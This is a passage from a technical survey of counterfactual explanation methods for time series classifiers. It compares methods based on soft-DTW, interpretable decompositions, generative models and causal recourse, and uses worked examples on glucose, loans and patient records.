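On TwoLeadECG, a dataset of heartbeats, the new method's DTW distance is a quarter of Glacier's and about a twentieth of M-CELS's. But the method changes the series three times as much as Glacier does and six times as much as M-CELS does.

The DTW scores favour the new method because they measure almost exactly what its loss minimises, as Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge. They also say their method has the best DTW score on every dataset, but on Earthquakes M-CELS scores 0.288 against their 0.775. Only 17 per cent of M-CELS's series there changed the prediction, so the original series probably already lay close to the other class.

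Low validity also distorts the other comparisons. Glacier has a DTW distance for GunPoint even though none of its counterfactuals for that dataset were valid, so the averages must include failed attempts. A failed attempt that barely changes the series will usually remain far from the chosen class, so the averages may make Glacier and M-CELS look less plausible than their valid counterfactuals are.

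The fairest comparisons are with M-CELS on Coffee and TwoLeadECG, where nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid. An isolation forest, which is not part of the loss, classed all of the new method's counterfactuals as inliers on both datasets, compared with 64 per cent of M-CELS's on Coffee and 88 per cent on TwoLeadECG. These gaps are better evidence for soft-DTW than the larger ones elsewhere in the table.

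Kostrzewa and colleagues point out that relying on neighbours works poorly if the chosen class contains several distinct patterns. Suppose a model marks patients as unstable when their pressure is either very low or very high. If five neighbours are steady at 60 and five at 180, the level with the lowest average squared distance is 120, which is normal, so the prediction term would have to pull the series away from that level. Soft-DTW is also slow on long records, because the time needed to compute it grows with the square of the length and the search has to compute it for every neighbour at every step.

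### Changing trends, rhythms and patterns

A method can also restrict the kinds of change it makes. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptCF*, split a series into parts that people can name, change those parts and put the series back together. One of their decompositions is

series = trend · time + bias + scale · (slow movement + variance · fast movement)

Trend is the slope of a straight line, bias is the average level and scale is the largest swing. Slow movement, fast movement and variance are whole sequences, and the variance describes how strongly the fast part fluctuates at each moment. Another version uses frequency bands, as TSEvo does, so it can change a rhythm directly. Unlike the summary features one might give to DiCE, these parts retain enough information to rebuild the series exactly, so one can keep using the original classifier.

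ConceptCF's genetic search begins with the nearest unlike neighbour and always keeps the best candidates, which guarantees a valid result if the model puts that neighbour in another class. It alters single numbers, such as the scale, by random amounts within their range in the training data. It replaces sequences with the corresponding ones from a training series, because random noise would turn slow movement into fast movement. The objective rewards a high probability, closeness and few changed parts, and penalises any increase in an autoencoder's outlier score. In one motion-sensor recording, the model would have predicted sitting instead of walking if the scale had been lower and the bias different. A user can read this as smaller movements and a different sensor orientation.

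Jutte and colleagues compared ConceptCF with five other methods on five datasets, using up to 100 test series from each. The table shows the increase in outlier score, where lower is better.

| Dataset | ConceptCF | Wachter-style search | Native Guide | TSEvo | Glacier | Sub-SpaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor | 0.72 | 2.64 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 1.35 |
| CBF | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
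| Coffee | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| ECG200 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 1.30 |
| GunPoint | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.08 |

ConceptCF comes second to Glacier on four datasets and fourth on CBF. Jutte and colleagues ran Glacier's latent space variant with the same autoencoder that ConceptCF uses to measure plausibility, which probably helped Glacier's scores. Glacier's counterfactuals were also the furthest from the original series on four of the five datasets.

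All of Glacier's counterfactuals were valid in this experiment, including those for GunPoint, where Kostrzewa and colleagues obtained no valid ones. The two teams used different classifiers and implementations, and Jutte and colleagues turned off early stopping. Glacier's low validity in the soft-DTW comparison was therefore due more to its setup than to the limits of the method.

ConceptCF's lead in sparsity is harder to interpret because Jutte and colleagues count changed parts for their own method, changed segments for Native Guide and Sub-SpaCE, and changed time points for the others. Changing only the bias counts as changing one part in six, even though it changes every reading. They argue that such a change is easier to understand, which is plausible, but they did not test this with users.

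Changing the interpretable parts of a series does not ensure that the result is possible either. If a patient's oxygen saturation averages 97 per cent and swings by 2 points either side, increasing the scale of the swings to 6 would produce readings of up to 103 per cent. That scale may still be within the training range, because other patients have lower averages and larger swings. The autoencoder may penalise the result, but limits on the separate parts do not prevent it.

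*MASCOTS* (Płudowski, Spinnato and colleagues, 2025) works with shorter patterns. It divides a window into blocks and labels each block low, medium or high relative to the rest of the window. It then trains a simpler model to imitate the classifier, based on how often each pattern of labels occurs. MASCOTS uses this model to find the pattern in the series that most supports the current prediction, and replaces that pattern with one that counts against the prediction. It repeats this until the prediction changes or it has made 20 swaps. A penalty favours replacements that resemble the pattern they replace.

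The explanation can then be written as a sentence. In one example, an abnormal ECG becomes normal after two swaps, and the first changes time points 10–25 to high, high, medium, low. But the method shifts all readings in a block by the same amount. If one block goes from medium to high and the next does not change, this adds a jump at their boundary of roughly one standard deviation of the window.

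On six single-channel datasets, fewer than half of MASCOTS's counterfactuals were valid. With the penalty on, MASCOTS left 71 per cent of readings unchanged and needed about three swaps when it succeeded. Płudowski and colleagues ran M-CELS for comparison, but switched off its smoothness term and its penalty on large weights because they found this improved validity.

### Similarity to real series and physical laws

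A penalty raises the loss when a series has an unrealistic feature, but the search can still return that series if the feature reduces the rest of the loss by more than the penalty. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for every unit by which diastolic pressure exceeds systolic. If a violation of 3 units avoids another change that would add 5 to the loss, the series with the lowest loss has impossible blood pressures. Increasing the penalty's weight fixes this case but may not fix others.

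A hard constraint rejects any candidate that violates it, however well the candidate scores on the search's other objectives. *Improving Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification Models in Healthcare Settings* describes a method that builds counterfactuals from shapelets and adds a separate realism check. What such a check can guarantee depends on its rule. If it compares the series with training data, it can still accept an impossible series that resembles the data.

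Suppose a water tank has sensors for its contents, inflow and outflow. In the training data, the outflow is closed, 2 litres flow in each minute and the contents rise at the same rate. A counterfactual might keep these flows but have the contents rise by 2.1 litres a minute. This series is smooth and, over a few minutes, very close to a real one under any of the distances above, but after an hour the tank has gained 6 litres more than flowed in. If the inflow were 20 litres a minute and the contents rose at that rate, the series would obey the physical law that the contents change by inflow minus outflow. It could still be far from anything in the training data, and a similarity penalty would count against it. An engineer who knows the law can let the search change only the flows and calculate the contents from them, so that every candidate obeys the law exactly.

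## What do generative models add?

Nobody can write down a law that governs 48 hours of vital signs, as an engineer can for a water tank. A generative model is a network that learns from example series to produce similar ones. A counterfactual method can restrict its search to series this network can produce, which in principle rules out impossible series without anyone having to list the rules they break.

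### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses a series x into a short list of numbers z, called its code, and the decoder rebuilds a series from the code. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt series as close to x as possible. Because the code has far fewer numbers than the series, it can't store each reading separately, and the networks have to rely on how readings vary together.

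Take the five correlated readings from earlier, and suppose the code is a single number and both networks are linear. The decoder with the smallest average squared error then turns z into

z · (0.92, 0.98, 1, 0.98, 0.92)

which captures 85 per cent of the variance. If the original series is 0 throughout and the middle reading must rise by 2, the only option is z = 2. This gives (1.85, 1.96, 2, 1.96, 1.85), with a D² of 4.3. The most plausible edit had a D² of 4 and the one-point spike 38.1. This decoder cannot produce the spike at all.

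Training an ordinary autoencoder does nothing to control what the decoder produces from codes unlike those of the training series. A variational autoencoder (VAE) reduces this problem. Its encoder gives a mean μ and a variance s² for each latent number, and training draws the code at random from that distribution before decoding it. The decoder therefore has to produce sensible series from a whole neighbourhood of codes. Training minimises

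squared reconstruction error + sum over latent numbers of ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The second part is the KL divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard normal one. It is zero when μ = 0 and s² = 1, and moving μ to 3 adds 4.5. Minimizing it pulls the codes of real series together around zero and leaves fewer gaps between them.

Pulling the codes together also loses information. With linear networks, the VAE keeps a direction of variation only if the variance along it exceeds one half, and it shrinks whatever it keeps. In the five-reading example, the overall level has a variance of 4.26 and the next direction, a steady rise or fall, has 0.45. The best linear VAE therefore reproduces the level, shrunk by 12 per cent towards the mean, and drops every rise and fall. A smaller weight on the KL term would preserve more but do less to keep the codes together.

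### Searching the latent space for each case

REVISE, which *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019) introduced, trains a VAE on the same data as the classifier. To explain a prediction, it looks for the code z that minimises

prediction loss for f(G(z)) + λ · distance between x and G(z)

where G is the decoder. This is Wachter and colleagues' search with one alteration. The optimiser adjusts the code instead of the readings, while the classifier and the distance still apply to the full decoded input.

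Bruss (2020) proposed Latent-CF, a simpler baseline that uses gradient descent in the latent space of an ordinary autoencoder. LatentCF++ adapts it to single-channel time series. It replaces plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its step sizes, and checks whether the predicted probability has crossed the decision threshold. With convolutional networks, 99 per cent of LatentCF++'s counterfactuals across 40 datasets were valid, compared with under 20 per cent for Latent-CF. Both methods search a latent space, so the improvement came from the optimiser and the added checks.

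LatentCF++ minimises only the squared gap between the predicted probability and the threshold, with no term for distance from the original. Its counterfactuals stay near the original only because the search starts from the original's latent code and stops at the threshold. How near they stay depends on the autoencoder. On the 20 larger datasets, the average distance was 0.39 with a convolutional autoencoder and 2.54 with a recurrent one, which rebuilt most series less accurately. The evaluation covered validity and distance but not plausibility.

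Another option is to train a classifier on the codes. *Clarity* (2022) does this for images and reports that gradients are up to ten times faster to compute than in REVISE, because they don't pass through the decoder. The counterfactual then explains the new classifier, not the original one, as it does when DiCE is used with summary features.

Changing one latent number usually changes every reading in the series, which makes the counterfactual hard to describe. Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification*, designed a latent space that allows edits to one segment at a time. Their method, CELT, groups the codes of the chosen class into clusters, pushes other codes away, and edits as few segments as possible.

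*GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) likewise trains a VAE to separate the classes, and starts its search from a prototype, a typical example. On radar recordings of gestures and on handwritten letters, it reports 18.7 per cent higher plausibility than earlier methods. Participants in a human study rated the GenFacts counterfactuals the easiest to interpret. Letters suit such a study because anyone can see whether a changed pen stroke still looks like a letter.

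### Producing the counterfactual in one pass

CF-VAE, the method that physicians preferred to DiCE for vasopressor predictions, does not search for each patient. Nagesh and colleagues train its encoder and decoder so that a patient's record goes in and a counterfactual X′ comes out. The loss is

squared change + KL divergence + λ₁ · prediction loss + λ₂ · absolute change

Both kinds of change are differences between X′ and the original X. The prediction loss is the cross-entropy between the fixed classifier's output for X′ and the opposite class, so it is large when the classifier confidently keeps its original prediction.

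To show what each term does, Nagesh and colleagues built up the loss on 4,000 synthetic points with two variables.

| Terms in the loss | Resulting counterfactuals |
|---|---|
| Prediction loss | Mostly in the other class, but many far outside the data |
| + squared change | Much closer, but almost all on the classifier's decision boundary |
| + KL divergence | More varied, with some further from the boundary, but often with both variables changed |
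| + absolute change | Still varied, with more of the changes confined to one variable |

Removing the last term has a similar effect on counterfactuals for patients. In two examples, the counterfactual changed systolic pressure, temperature and respiratory rate without this term, but with it only systolic pressure changed much. Without the prediction loss, the best output would be a copy of the original. Nagesh and colleagues did not remove the squared-change term from the full loss, but the absolute-change term would still keep the counterfactual near the original.

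No term in CF-VAE's loss compares the counterfactual with real patients in the other class. An ordinary VAE's decoder learns what real records look like by reconstructing them. CF-VAE's decoder is trained to produce altered records, which resemble real patients largely because each stays close to the patient it was generated from. This weakens the evidence from the likelihood scores described earlier, because a counterfactual that hardly differs from a real patient will be about as likely as that patient. The physicians' ratings are better evidence because a physician had to find the change relevant as well as believable.

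Improving one term can also worsen another. When Nagesh and colleagues raised the weight λ₁ from 1 to 100,000, with the absolute-change term switched off, more counterfactuals were valid but their likelihood fell. A hospital would have to choose this weight before training and use the same value for every patient.

The advantage of a single pass is speed. CF-VAE took 0.001 seconds per counterfactual and REVISE took 0.38, but training took 180 seconds for CF-VAE and 10 for REVISE. CF-VAE therefore takes less time in total only after about 450 patients.

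### Learning a policy from rewards

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* describes a method that needs only the classifier's predictions, whereas CF-VAE needs its gradients. The method treats the task as a one-step contextual bandit, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system observes a situation, takes one action and immediately receives a reward. The situation is the original series' code, its current class and the chosen class. The action is a complete new code of 8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A fixed decoder turns this code into a series, and the reward is 1 if the classifier puts that series in the chosen class and 0 otherwise.

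A reward of 0 or 1 does not show which way to adjust the code. The method therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the situation and the action. The critic's output varies smoothly, so its gradient can guide the actor, the network that proposes codes. The actor's loss also penalises the decoded series' distance from the original. During 50,000 training steps, the method adds random noise to the proposed codes to explore alternatives, and stores past attempts in a replay buffer for reuse.

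On 13 single-channel datasets, about 95 per cent of the policy's counterfactuals were valid on average, with rates between roughly 80 and 100 per cent. Info-CELS and TimeX, which uses averages of real series as a guide, often came close to 100 per cent but fell below 70 on some datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the policy's average outlier score was about 0.15 under the isolation forest and close to zero under the other two detectors. Its counterfactuals changed the series more in total than those from methods that edit readings directly.

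Once the policy is trained, each new counterfactual takes milliseconds. On small datasets such as Coffee, with 28 test series, training the policy took longer than running the other methods' searches. On the largest test sets, with at least one or two thousand series, the policy took the least total time, even including training.

A further experiment shows that plausibility doesn't depend on the decoder alone. Without the replay buffer, the policy's valid counterfactuals had noticeably higher and more variable outlier scores, even though an autoencoder's decoder also produced them. The reward doesn't measure plausibility, so a code that decodes to a strange series gets the same reward as one that decodes to a normal series, if both change the prediction.

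### Adversarial generators

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network learns to produce realistic series by competing with a discriminator network, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. As the generator improves, the discriminator's accuracy falls towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing. To produce counterfactuals, one adds the classifier and also rewards the generator for changing the classifier's prediction.

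Lang, Ilg and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series*, built SPARCE on this design. Its generator reads the original and outputs a change δ for each cell, which the method adds to the original. The generator's last step, the sparsity layer, calculates two numbers a and b for each cell and sets

δ = max(0, a) − max(0, b)

With a = 0.4 and b = −0.2, the reading rises by 0.4. With a = −0.3 and b = 0.5, it falls by 0.5. When both numbers are negative, δ is exactly zero, so the generator can easily leave a cell unchanged. An ordinary output layer could do this only by outputting exactly zero.

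The loss has five terms: the discriminator's output, the prediction loss, the total absolute change, the number of changed cells and a smoothness term. The smoothness term adds up the sizes of the steps in δ between consecutive time points, so it doesn't penalise peaks that were already in the original. With several channels, it also favours changes that happen together. If two channels each step up by 1, the penalty is √2 (about 1.41) when they do so at the same time and 2 when they do so at different times. In a single channel, however, a sudden spike in δ is penalised no more than a gradual rise and fall of the same height, as with the absolute steps in ICE.

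Lang and colleagues compared SPARCE with an ordinary GAN, which outputs a complete series, and with CounteRGAN, which outputs changes but has no sparsity layer. Each table cell gives the results for the ordinary GAN, CounteRGAN and SPARCE, in that order. The prediction error is 0 when every counterfactual fully reaches the chosen class.

| Dataset | Average change per cell | Cells changed | Prediction error |
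|---|---|---|---|
| Ball catching | 0.22 / 0.12 / 0.09 | 100% / 100% / 27% | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Phone motion sensors | 0.71 / 0.33 / 0.22 | 100% / 100% / 22% | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Moving Box (synthetic) | 0.87 / 0.59 / 0.40 | 100% / 100% / 30% | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.00 |

The sparsity layer produces nearly all of SPARCE's sparsity. In the ball-catching data, SPARCE changed 32 per cent of cells with neither the penalty on the number of changed cells nor the smoothness term, and 33 per cent when the penalty was added. This is probably because small adjustments do not change the number of changed cells, so the penalty gives gradient descent no direction.

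The evidence on plausibility is thinner. The ball-catching records track the positions of people's arms, and the distance between two joints should stay roughly constant. SPARCE's counterfactuals matched the real distances most closely of the methods tested, though Lang and colleagues note that the angles between joints also need checking. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the discriminator's real examples come from the original series' class or the chosen class. The generator would learn what the chosen class looks like only if the examples came from that class.

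Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TriShGAN*, continue this line of work with a GAN for multichannel series. They see learning from the whole distribution as a way to avoid rigidly substituting a neighbour's segments.

Time-CF combines a GAN with that kind of substitution. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification*, train TimeGAN, a GAN for time series, on every class except the original's. They use shapelets to decide which segments matter, cut those segments out of the generated series and paste them into the original. The method recommends the result that changes the prediction while altering the fewest time points. The donor series is synthetic, but a pasted segment can still begin or end with a jump, as in Native Guide.

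Huang and colleagues tested Time-CF with four classifiers on each of four datasets. Averaged over the classifiers, it found counterfactuals for 88 to 96 per cent of series on three datasets, but for only 17 per cent on Wafer, where one class is much rarer than the other. The rate for each classifier on each dataset is a multiple of one sixth, so each may have been calculated from as few as six series. Huang and colleagues also kept only the counterfactuals with the lowest outlier rates before measuring plausibility, so their plausibility results don't show how often Time-CF produces outliers.

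### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds random noise to real series in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to predict the noise at each step. The model then generates a new series by starting from pure noise and removing the predicted noise step by step. *TarDiff* (2025) uses this process to generate synthetic health records.

To steer the process towards a class y, one can use an identity that *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) applies to images:

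∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The first gradient on the right points towards realistic inputs, and the second towards inputs that a classifier assigns to y. At each step, the method moves in both directions, with an adjustable weight on the second. This combines plausibility and validity, but the classifier has to work on noisy inputs. A hospital's existing classifier was probably not trained on partly noised records, and counterfactuals generated with a separate classifier may not change the original one's prediction.

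Starting from pure noise would also produce a series unrelated to the patient. One remedy is to add only some noise to the original and then remove it under guidance. The partly noised series is

√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. With a = 0.81, the original keeps 90 per cent of its size. With a = 0.01, it keeps 10 per cent. Little noise leaves little room to change the series, and a lot of noise erases the patient.

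Researchers have only begun to use diffusion to explain time series classifiers, and much of the related work uses "counterfactual" in another sense. *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) estimates how an observed series would have looked in a different context. *Counterfactual Probabilistic Diffusion with Expert Models* (2025) makes similar estimates, guided by an expert's differential equations. Neither looks for the change that would reverse a classifier's prediction. The second paper suggests a way to add known physical laws to a diffusion-based explanation, though it describes choosing the guidance strength as a key bottleneck.

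### How generated series go wrong

The decoder's output can differ from the original before any search begins. For example, the readings (1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1) fall steadily and have an unremarkable D² of 5.8, but the one-number autoencoder gives them the code 0 and rebuilds them as a flat line. If the middle reading must rise by 2, the counterfactual is again (1.85, 1.96, 2, 1.96, 1.85), and a reader would wrongly conclude that the fall must stop for the model's prediction to change. In LatentCF++, the search can end immediately if the rebuilt series is already across the threshold, and the counterfactual then differs from the original only by reconstruction error.

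Reconstruction error is the best-documented failure of generative models. *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* (Marks, 2026) reports an R² of about 0.47 for reconstructed recordings of brain activity, so the decoder misses more than half of the variance. Lang and colleagues isolate the effect better by comparing an ordinary GAN, which generates a whole series, with CounteRGAN, which generates a change to the original series but is otherwise the same. Generating a change reduced the distance from the original by between 32 and 54 per cent.

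A latent search can use the same remedy by adding only the difference between two decoded series to the original:

x′ = x + G(z′) − G(z)

For the falling series this gives (2.85, 2.46, 2, 1.46, 0.85), which still falls. But the decoder did not produce this sum, so it can break a limit that both decoded series stay within. For example, if a patient's oxygen saturation is 99 per cent and the two decoded values are 95 and 98, the result is 102, which is above the maximum of 100.

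Over-smoothed output is harder to detect. If a code doesn't determine whether a spike occurs at hour 10 or hour 11, the decoder minimises its squared error with a bump of half the height at both. Most plausibility measures would not penalise this, because they penalise series for being too unusual, not too ordinary. In the five-reading example, D² averages 5 for real series and 1 for their smoothed reconstructions, so the reconstructions look more plausible than the data by that measure.

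Glacier's latent space variant did best in the ConceptCF comparison, where its own autoencoder supplied the outlier scores. It did not do best in the policy-learning comparison, where detectors trained directly on the data gave it scores of up to 1.0, the worst possible. The choice of measure may explain the difference, although the implementations also differed. Even so, a score from the generator's own autoencoder is weak evidence that a series is realistic.

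A search can also leave the region where the decoder's output is realistic. The model in an earlier example responds to the height of the middle reading above its neighbours. The one-number decoder moves all five readings almost equally, so raising this model's score by 2 takes a code of about 104. The decoded series, (96, 102, 104, 102, 96), is smooth, but real readings rarely go beyond 3. Marks checks for related problems by re-encoding each decoded counterfactual. If the new code is far from the intended one, the decoder has probably produced something unlike its training data.

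Limiting the codes to a normal range would prevent this, but the method would then find no counterfactual. Other failures come from the search. Nagesh and colleagues attribute REVISE's low validity on patients' records to a search that did not converge. LatentCF++ shows that a better optimiser can help a great deal, but no optimiser can find a series that the decoder can't produce.

Whether generative models reduce the diversity of counterfactuals is largely untested. Nagesh and colleagues mention lower diversity as a potential weakness of a smooth latent space but do not measure it. The one-number decoder is an extreme case because it produces only one series for each value of the middle reading. A trained policy also returns one counterfactual for each series and chosen class, whereas Time-CF keeps every generated series that changes the prediction.

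The risk is greatest for unusual patients, because several of these methods favour typical series by design. Marks targets the centre of the chosen class, and the KL term in a VAE penalises codes far from zero. Diffusion has a similar effect. If a reading x has mean 0 and variance 1 across patients, adding noise and removing it perfectly, without guidance, returns a · x on average. With a = 0.5, a reading 3 standard deviations above the mean averages 1.5 afterwards.

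The direct evidence for this comes from images. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024), which proposes a competing approach, reviewed earlier diffusion results for faces and handwritten digits and found that they had largely discarded what was individual to each picture. For time series, Nagesh and colleagues and the policy-learning paper report results across all test cases, but not separately for unusual ones. A good average could therefore hide poor counterfactuals for the patients who differ most from the training data. A generator may also smooth away permanent traits, such as age. *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) introduced CounTS, which aims to infer such traits and hold them fixed.

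## How should a change at one time carry forward to later times?

A generator that keeps a patient's age fixed can still return a series that no action could produce. It may change past readings, as the most plausible edit did in the five-point example, or get the effects on later readings wrong. Chukwu and colleagues give the example of an app for people with type 2 diabetes, in which a counterfactual might suggest eating less carbohydrate at one time to avoid high blood glucose. This change also affects later glucose readings, which the person can't set separately. Chukwu and colleagues propose changing the series at one time point and modelling the effect on the rest before getting a new prediction from the classifier.

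### A meal and three glucose readings

An invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose someone's glucose, in milligrams per decilitre, follows

G(t+1) = 20 + 0.8 · G(t) + 2 · C(t) + u(t+1)

where C(t) is the carbohydrate eaten at hour t, in grams, and u(t+1) covers everything else that affects the next reading, such as exercise. At hour 0 the person has a glucose of 110 and eats 50 g. The next three readings are 200, 190 and 170. Without u, the equation would give 208, 180 and 172, so the three values of u must be −8, 10 and −2.

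Now suppose the person had eaten 20 g less and nothing else had been different. Running the equation again with the same values of u gives 160, 158 and 144.4, which are 40, 32 and 25.6 below the recorded readings. The constant and the values of u cancel when we subtract one series from the other, so

next deviation = 0.8 × present deviation + 2 × change in carbohydrate

Solving this for the last quantity gives the change in food that any edited series would need:

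change in carbohydrate = (next deviation − 0.8 × present deviation) / 2

| Series | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Carbohydrate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 200 | 190 | 170 | 50 g at hour 0 |
| Smaller meal | 160 | 158 | 144.4 | 30 g at hour 0 |
| Only hour 1 lowered by 32 | 168 | 190 | 170 | 34 g at hour 0, 12.8 g at hour 1 |
| Only hour 2 lowered by 32 | 200 | 158 | 170 | 50 g at hour 0, −16 g at hour 1, 12.8 g at hour 2 |

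Lowering only the first reading requires eating 16 g less. An hour later, glucose would still be 25.6 below the recorded value, so the person would have to eat 12.8 g extra to return to it. Changing this one reading therefore requires two opposite actions. Lowering only the second reading would require eating a negative amount. The series 200, 158, 170 is plausible, and a run after the meal might produce it, but no change in diet could.

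Distance and sparsity don't measure how much a person's food intake would have to change to produce a counterfactual. Suppose a classifier flags any record whose three glucose readings average more than 176. The average here is 186.7, so the readings must fall by a total of 32. Lowering only the first reading by 32 would do this. So would eating 6.6 g less at hour 0, which lowers the three readings by 13.1, 10.5 and 8.4. The total change in glucose is the same, and sparsity favours the single edited reading. But producing that edit would require changes in food totalling 28.8 g, over four times as much as the smaller meal.

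### Minimising the cost of actions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, search for the cheapest action, as in the earlier definition of recourse:

minimise over available actions A:  cost(A)  subject to  f(X_A) giving the chosen prediction

X_A is the input that results from the actions, side effects included, and the user can require it to be plausible.

Computing X_A takes a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. The glucose equation is an example. The result, a structural counterfactual, comes from three steps proposed by Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference:

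1. Abduction works out the noise terms from the record. In the example they are −8, 10 and −2.
2. Action changes the equation for whatever the person acts on, here by setting the meal to 30 g.
3. Prediction runs the equations again with the same noise terms.

If the noise is simply added, as here, a variable that nobody acts on directly becomes

new value = old value + m(new causes) − m(old causes)

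where m is the part of its equation without the noise. The first step ties the result to this person on this day, because whatever made the second reading 10 higher than expected still does so after the smaller meal.

Karimi and colleagues prove that treating each difference between the original and its nearest counterfactual as an action generally leads to that counterfactual only if the changed variables affect no others. In a series where each reading affects the next, only the last time point meets that condition. To reach the counterfactual by changing an earlier reading, the person must also hold every affected variable at its old value, which is the purpose of the extra 12.8 g.

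Their main example is a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactual has $5,000 more in savings. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and together these are enough for approval. Relative to each variable's range, the raise is about half as large a change as the extra $5,000 in savings, although the applicant ends up further from the starting point.

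Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on 50 people whom a model rated as credit risks. Treating nearest counterfactuals as actions took 39 per cent more effort on average than their solution when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. They had already proved that their solution can't take more effort if the causal model is right. The experiment therefore measures how much effort it saves but doesn't test the causal equations, which they fitted by linear regression.

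The action step can take two forms. A hard intervention sets a variable regardless of its usual causes, as a greenhouse does with temperature. An additive intervention leaves those causes in place. Karimi and colleagues give the example of injected insulin, which doesn't switch off the body's own regulation. Suppose two doses an hour apart each lower the next glucose reading by 30. If they are hard interventions that set each reading 30 below its recorded value, the deviations are −30 and −30. If they are additive, 0.8 of the first deviation carries over, and the second is 0.8 × (−30) − 30 = −54. A plan that treated additive doses as hard interventions would therefore lower the second reading 1.8 times as far as intended.

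Any recommendation needs stable conditions. The three steps also require the right equations and no unrecorded common causes. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that the true causal model is generally unknown in practice. A moderate error in the equations can make the advice fail. If a deviation in glucose shrinks by half each hour instead of by a fifth, the cut of 6.6 g lowers the average to 179 instead of 176, and the classifier still flags the record. An unrecorded common cause can also make the advice fail. If people tend to exercise on the days they eat less, a model fitted to their records may attribute part of the effect of exercise to eating less.

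### Constraints from partial causal knowledge

In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) argue that statistical constraints alone can't settle whether a counterfactual is feasible, because feasibility depends on causal relationships. Their method needs less than a full causal model. It is separate from DiCE, which Tan and Sharma also co-authored, but it followed from DiCE's filter for education and age.

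Their main proposal replaces the distance term in the search. A variable with no known causes is still compared with its original value. For a variable with known causes, the term becomes

distance between x′ and m(causes in the counterfactual)

This keeps each variable consistent with its causes, but it omits the abduction step. After the 30 g meal, the glucose series with zero penalty is 168, 154.4, 143.5, while the structural counterfactual is 160, 158, 144.4. The first is what the equation predicts for anyone who starts at 110 and eats 30 g. The recorded series has a penalty of 8 + 10 + 2 = 20 because of its noise terms, so the search can reduce the penalty by changing readings even where the prediction doesn't require it.

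If nobody knows the equations, the user can supply simpler rules. If a quantity can only rise, such as age, a counterfactual that lowers it is penalised by the size of the fall. When one variable raises another, Mahajan and colleagues fit a straight line whose slope must be positive and use it as the approximate equation. A third option is to fine-tune a VAE on yes-or-no judgements of feasibility. With 100 labelled counterfactuals, nearly 80 per cent of its output obeyed the rule that age can't fall.

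They compared these options with CEM, which uses an autoencoder to keep counterfactuals close to the training data. All the methods changed the prediction every time. For obeying the causal rule, CEM scored zero on a small synthetic dataset and about 40 per cent on the grape and income datasets, and the causal methods did better on all three. For the income data, the researchers kept only low earners over 35 and high earners under 45, so high earners in the sample tended to be younger, but the rule forbade making anyone younger. This shows that a method can stay close to the data and still break a causal rule, but not how often that happens, because the sample was chosen to produce the conflict.

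All of this work used tabular data. One could apply the same penalties to a time series by treating each reading as an effect of earlier readings, but would still have to supply or fit the equation that links them.

### Causal models built for time series

CounTS, the method in *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations*, applies the three steps to time series but doesn't carry a change forward. It assumes a causal graph in which the series affects an internal representation, which then affects the prediction. Hidden traits influence both the representation and the prediction. Global traits, such as age, stay the same throughout, while local traits can vary over time.

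CounTS explains a prediction by inferring the traits from the series and its predicted class, then using gradients to search for another series that makes the chosen class probable with the traits unchanged. A theorem shows that the effect of replacing the series can be calculated from ordinary probabilities once the distribution of the traits is known. This result depends on the assumed graph and doesn't guarantee that the network has inferred the right traits.

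The action step in CounTS replaces the whole series at once. No equation makes a reading depend on the one before it, so CounTS could lower one glucose reading and leave the next as recorded. CounTS also explains only its own predictions, so a hospital would have to use it in place of an existing classifier. On recordings of sleepers' breathing, its accuracy ranged from 2.7 percentage points below to 1.7 above that of the model used with the other methods.

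The breathing recordings also test whether counterfactuals limit their changes to the intended period. Each case has two successive 30-second segments, and the counterfactual should change the predicted sleep stage of the second while leaving the first alone. The measure is the change in the second segment divided by the change in the first. CounTS averaged 1.34, CounteRGAN 1.18, and a search based on Wachter and colleagues' method 1.16, with similar validity. Even at 1.34, the first segment changes about three-quarters as much as the second, though it ends before the second begins. Fixing the first segment's columns, as DiCE allows, would reduce that change to zero.

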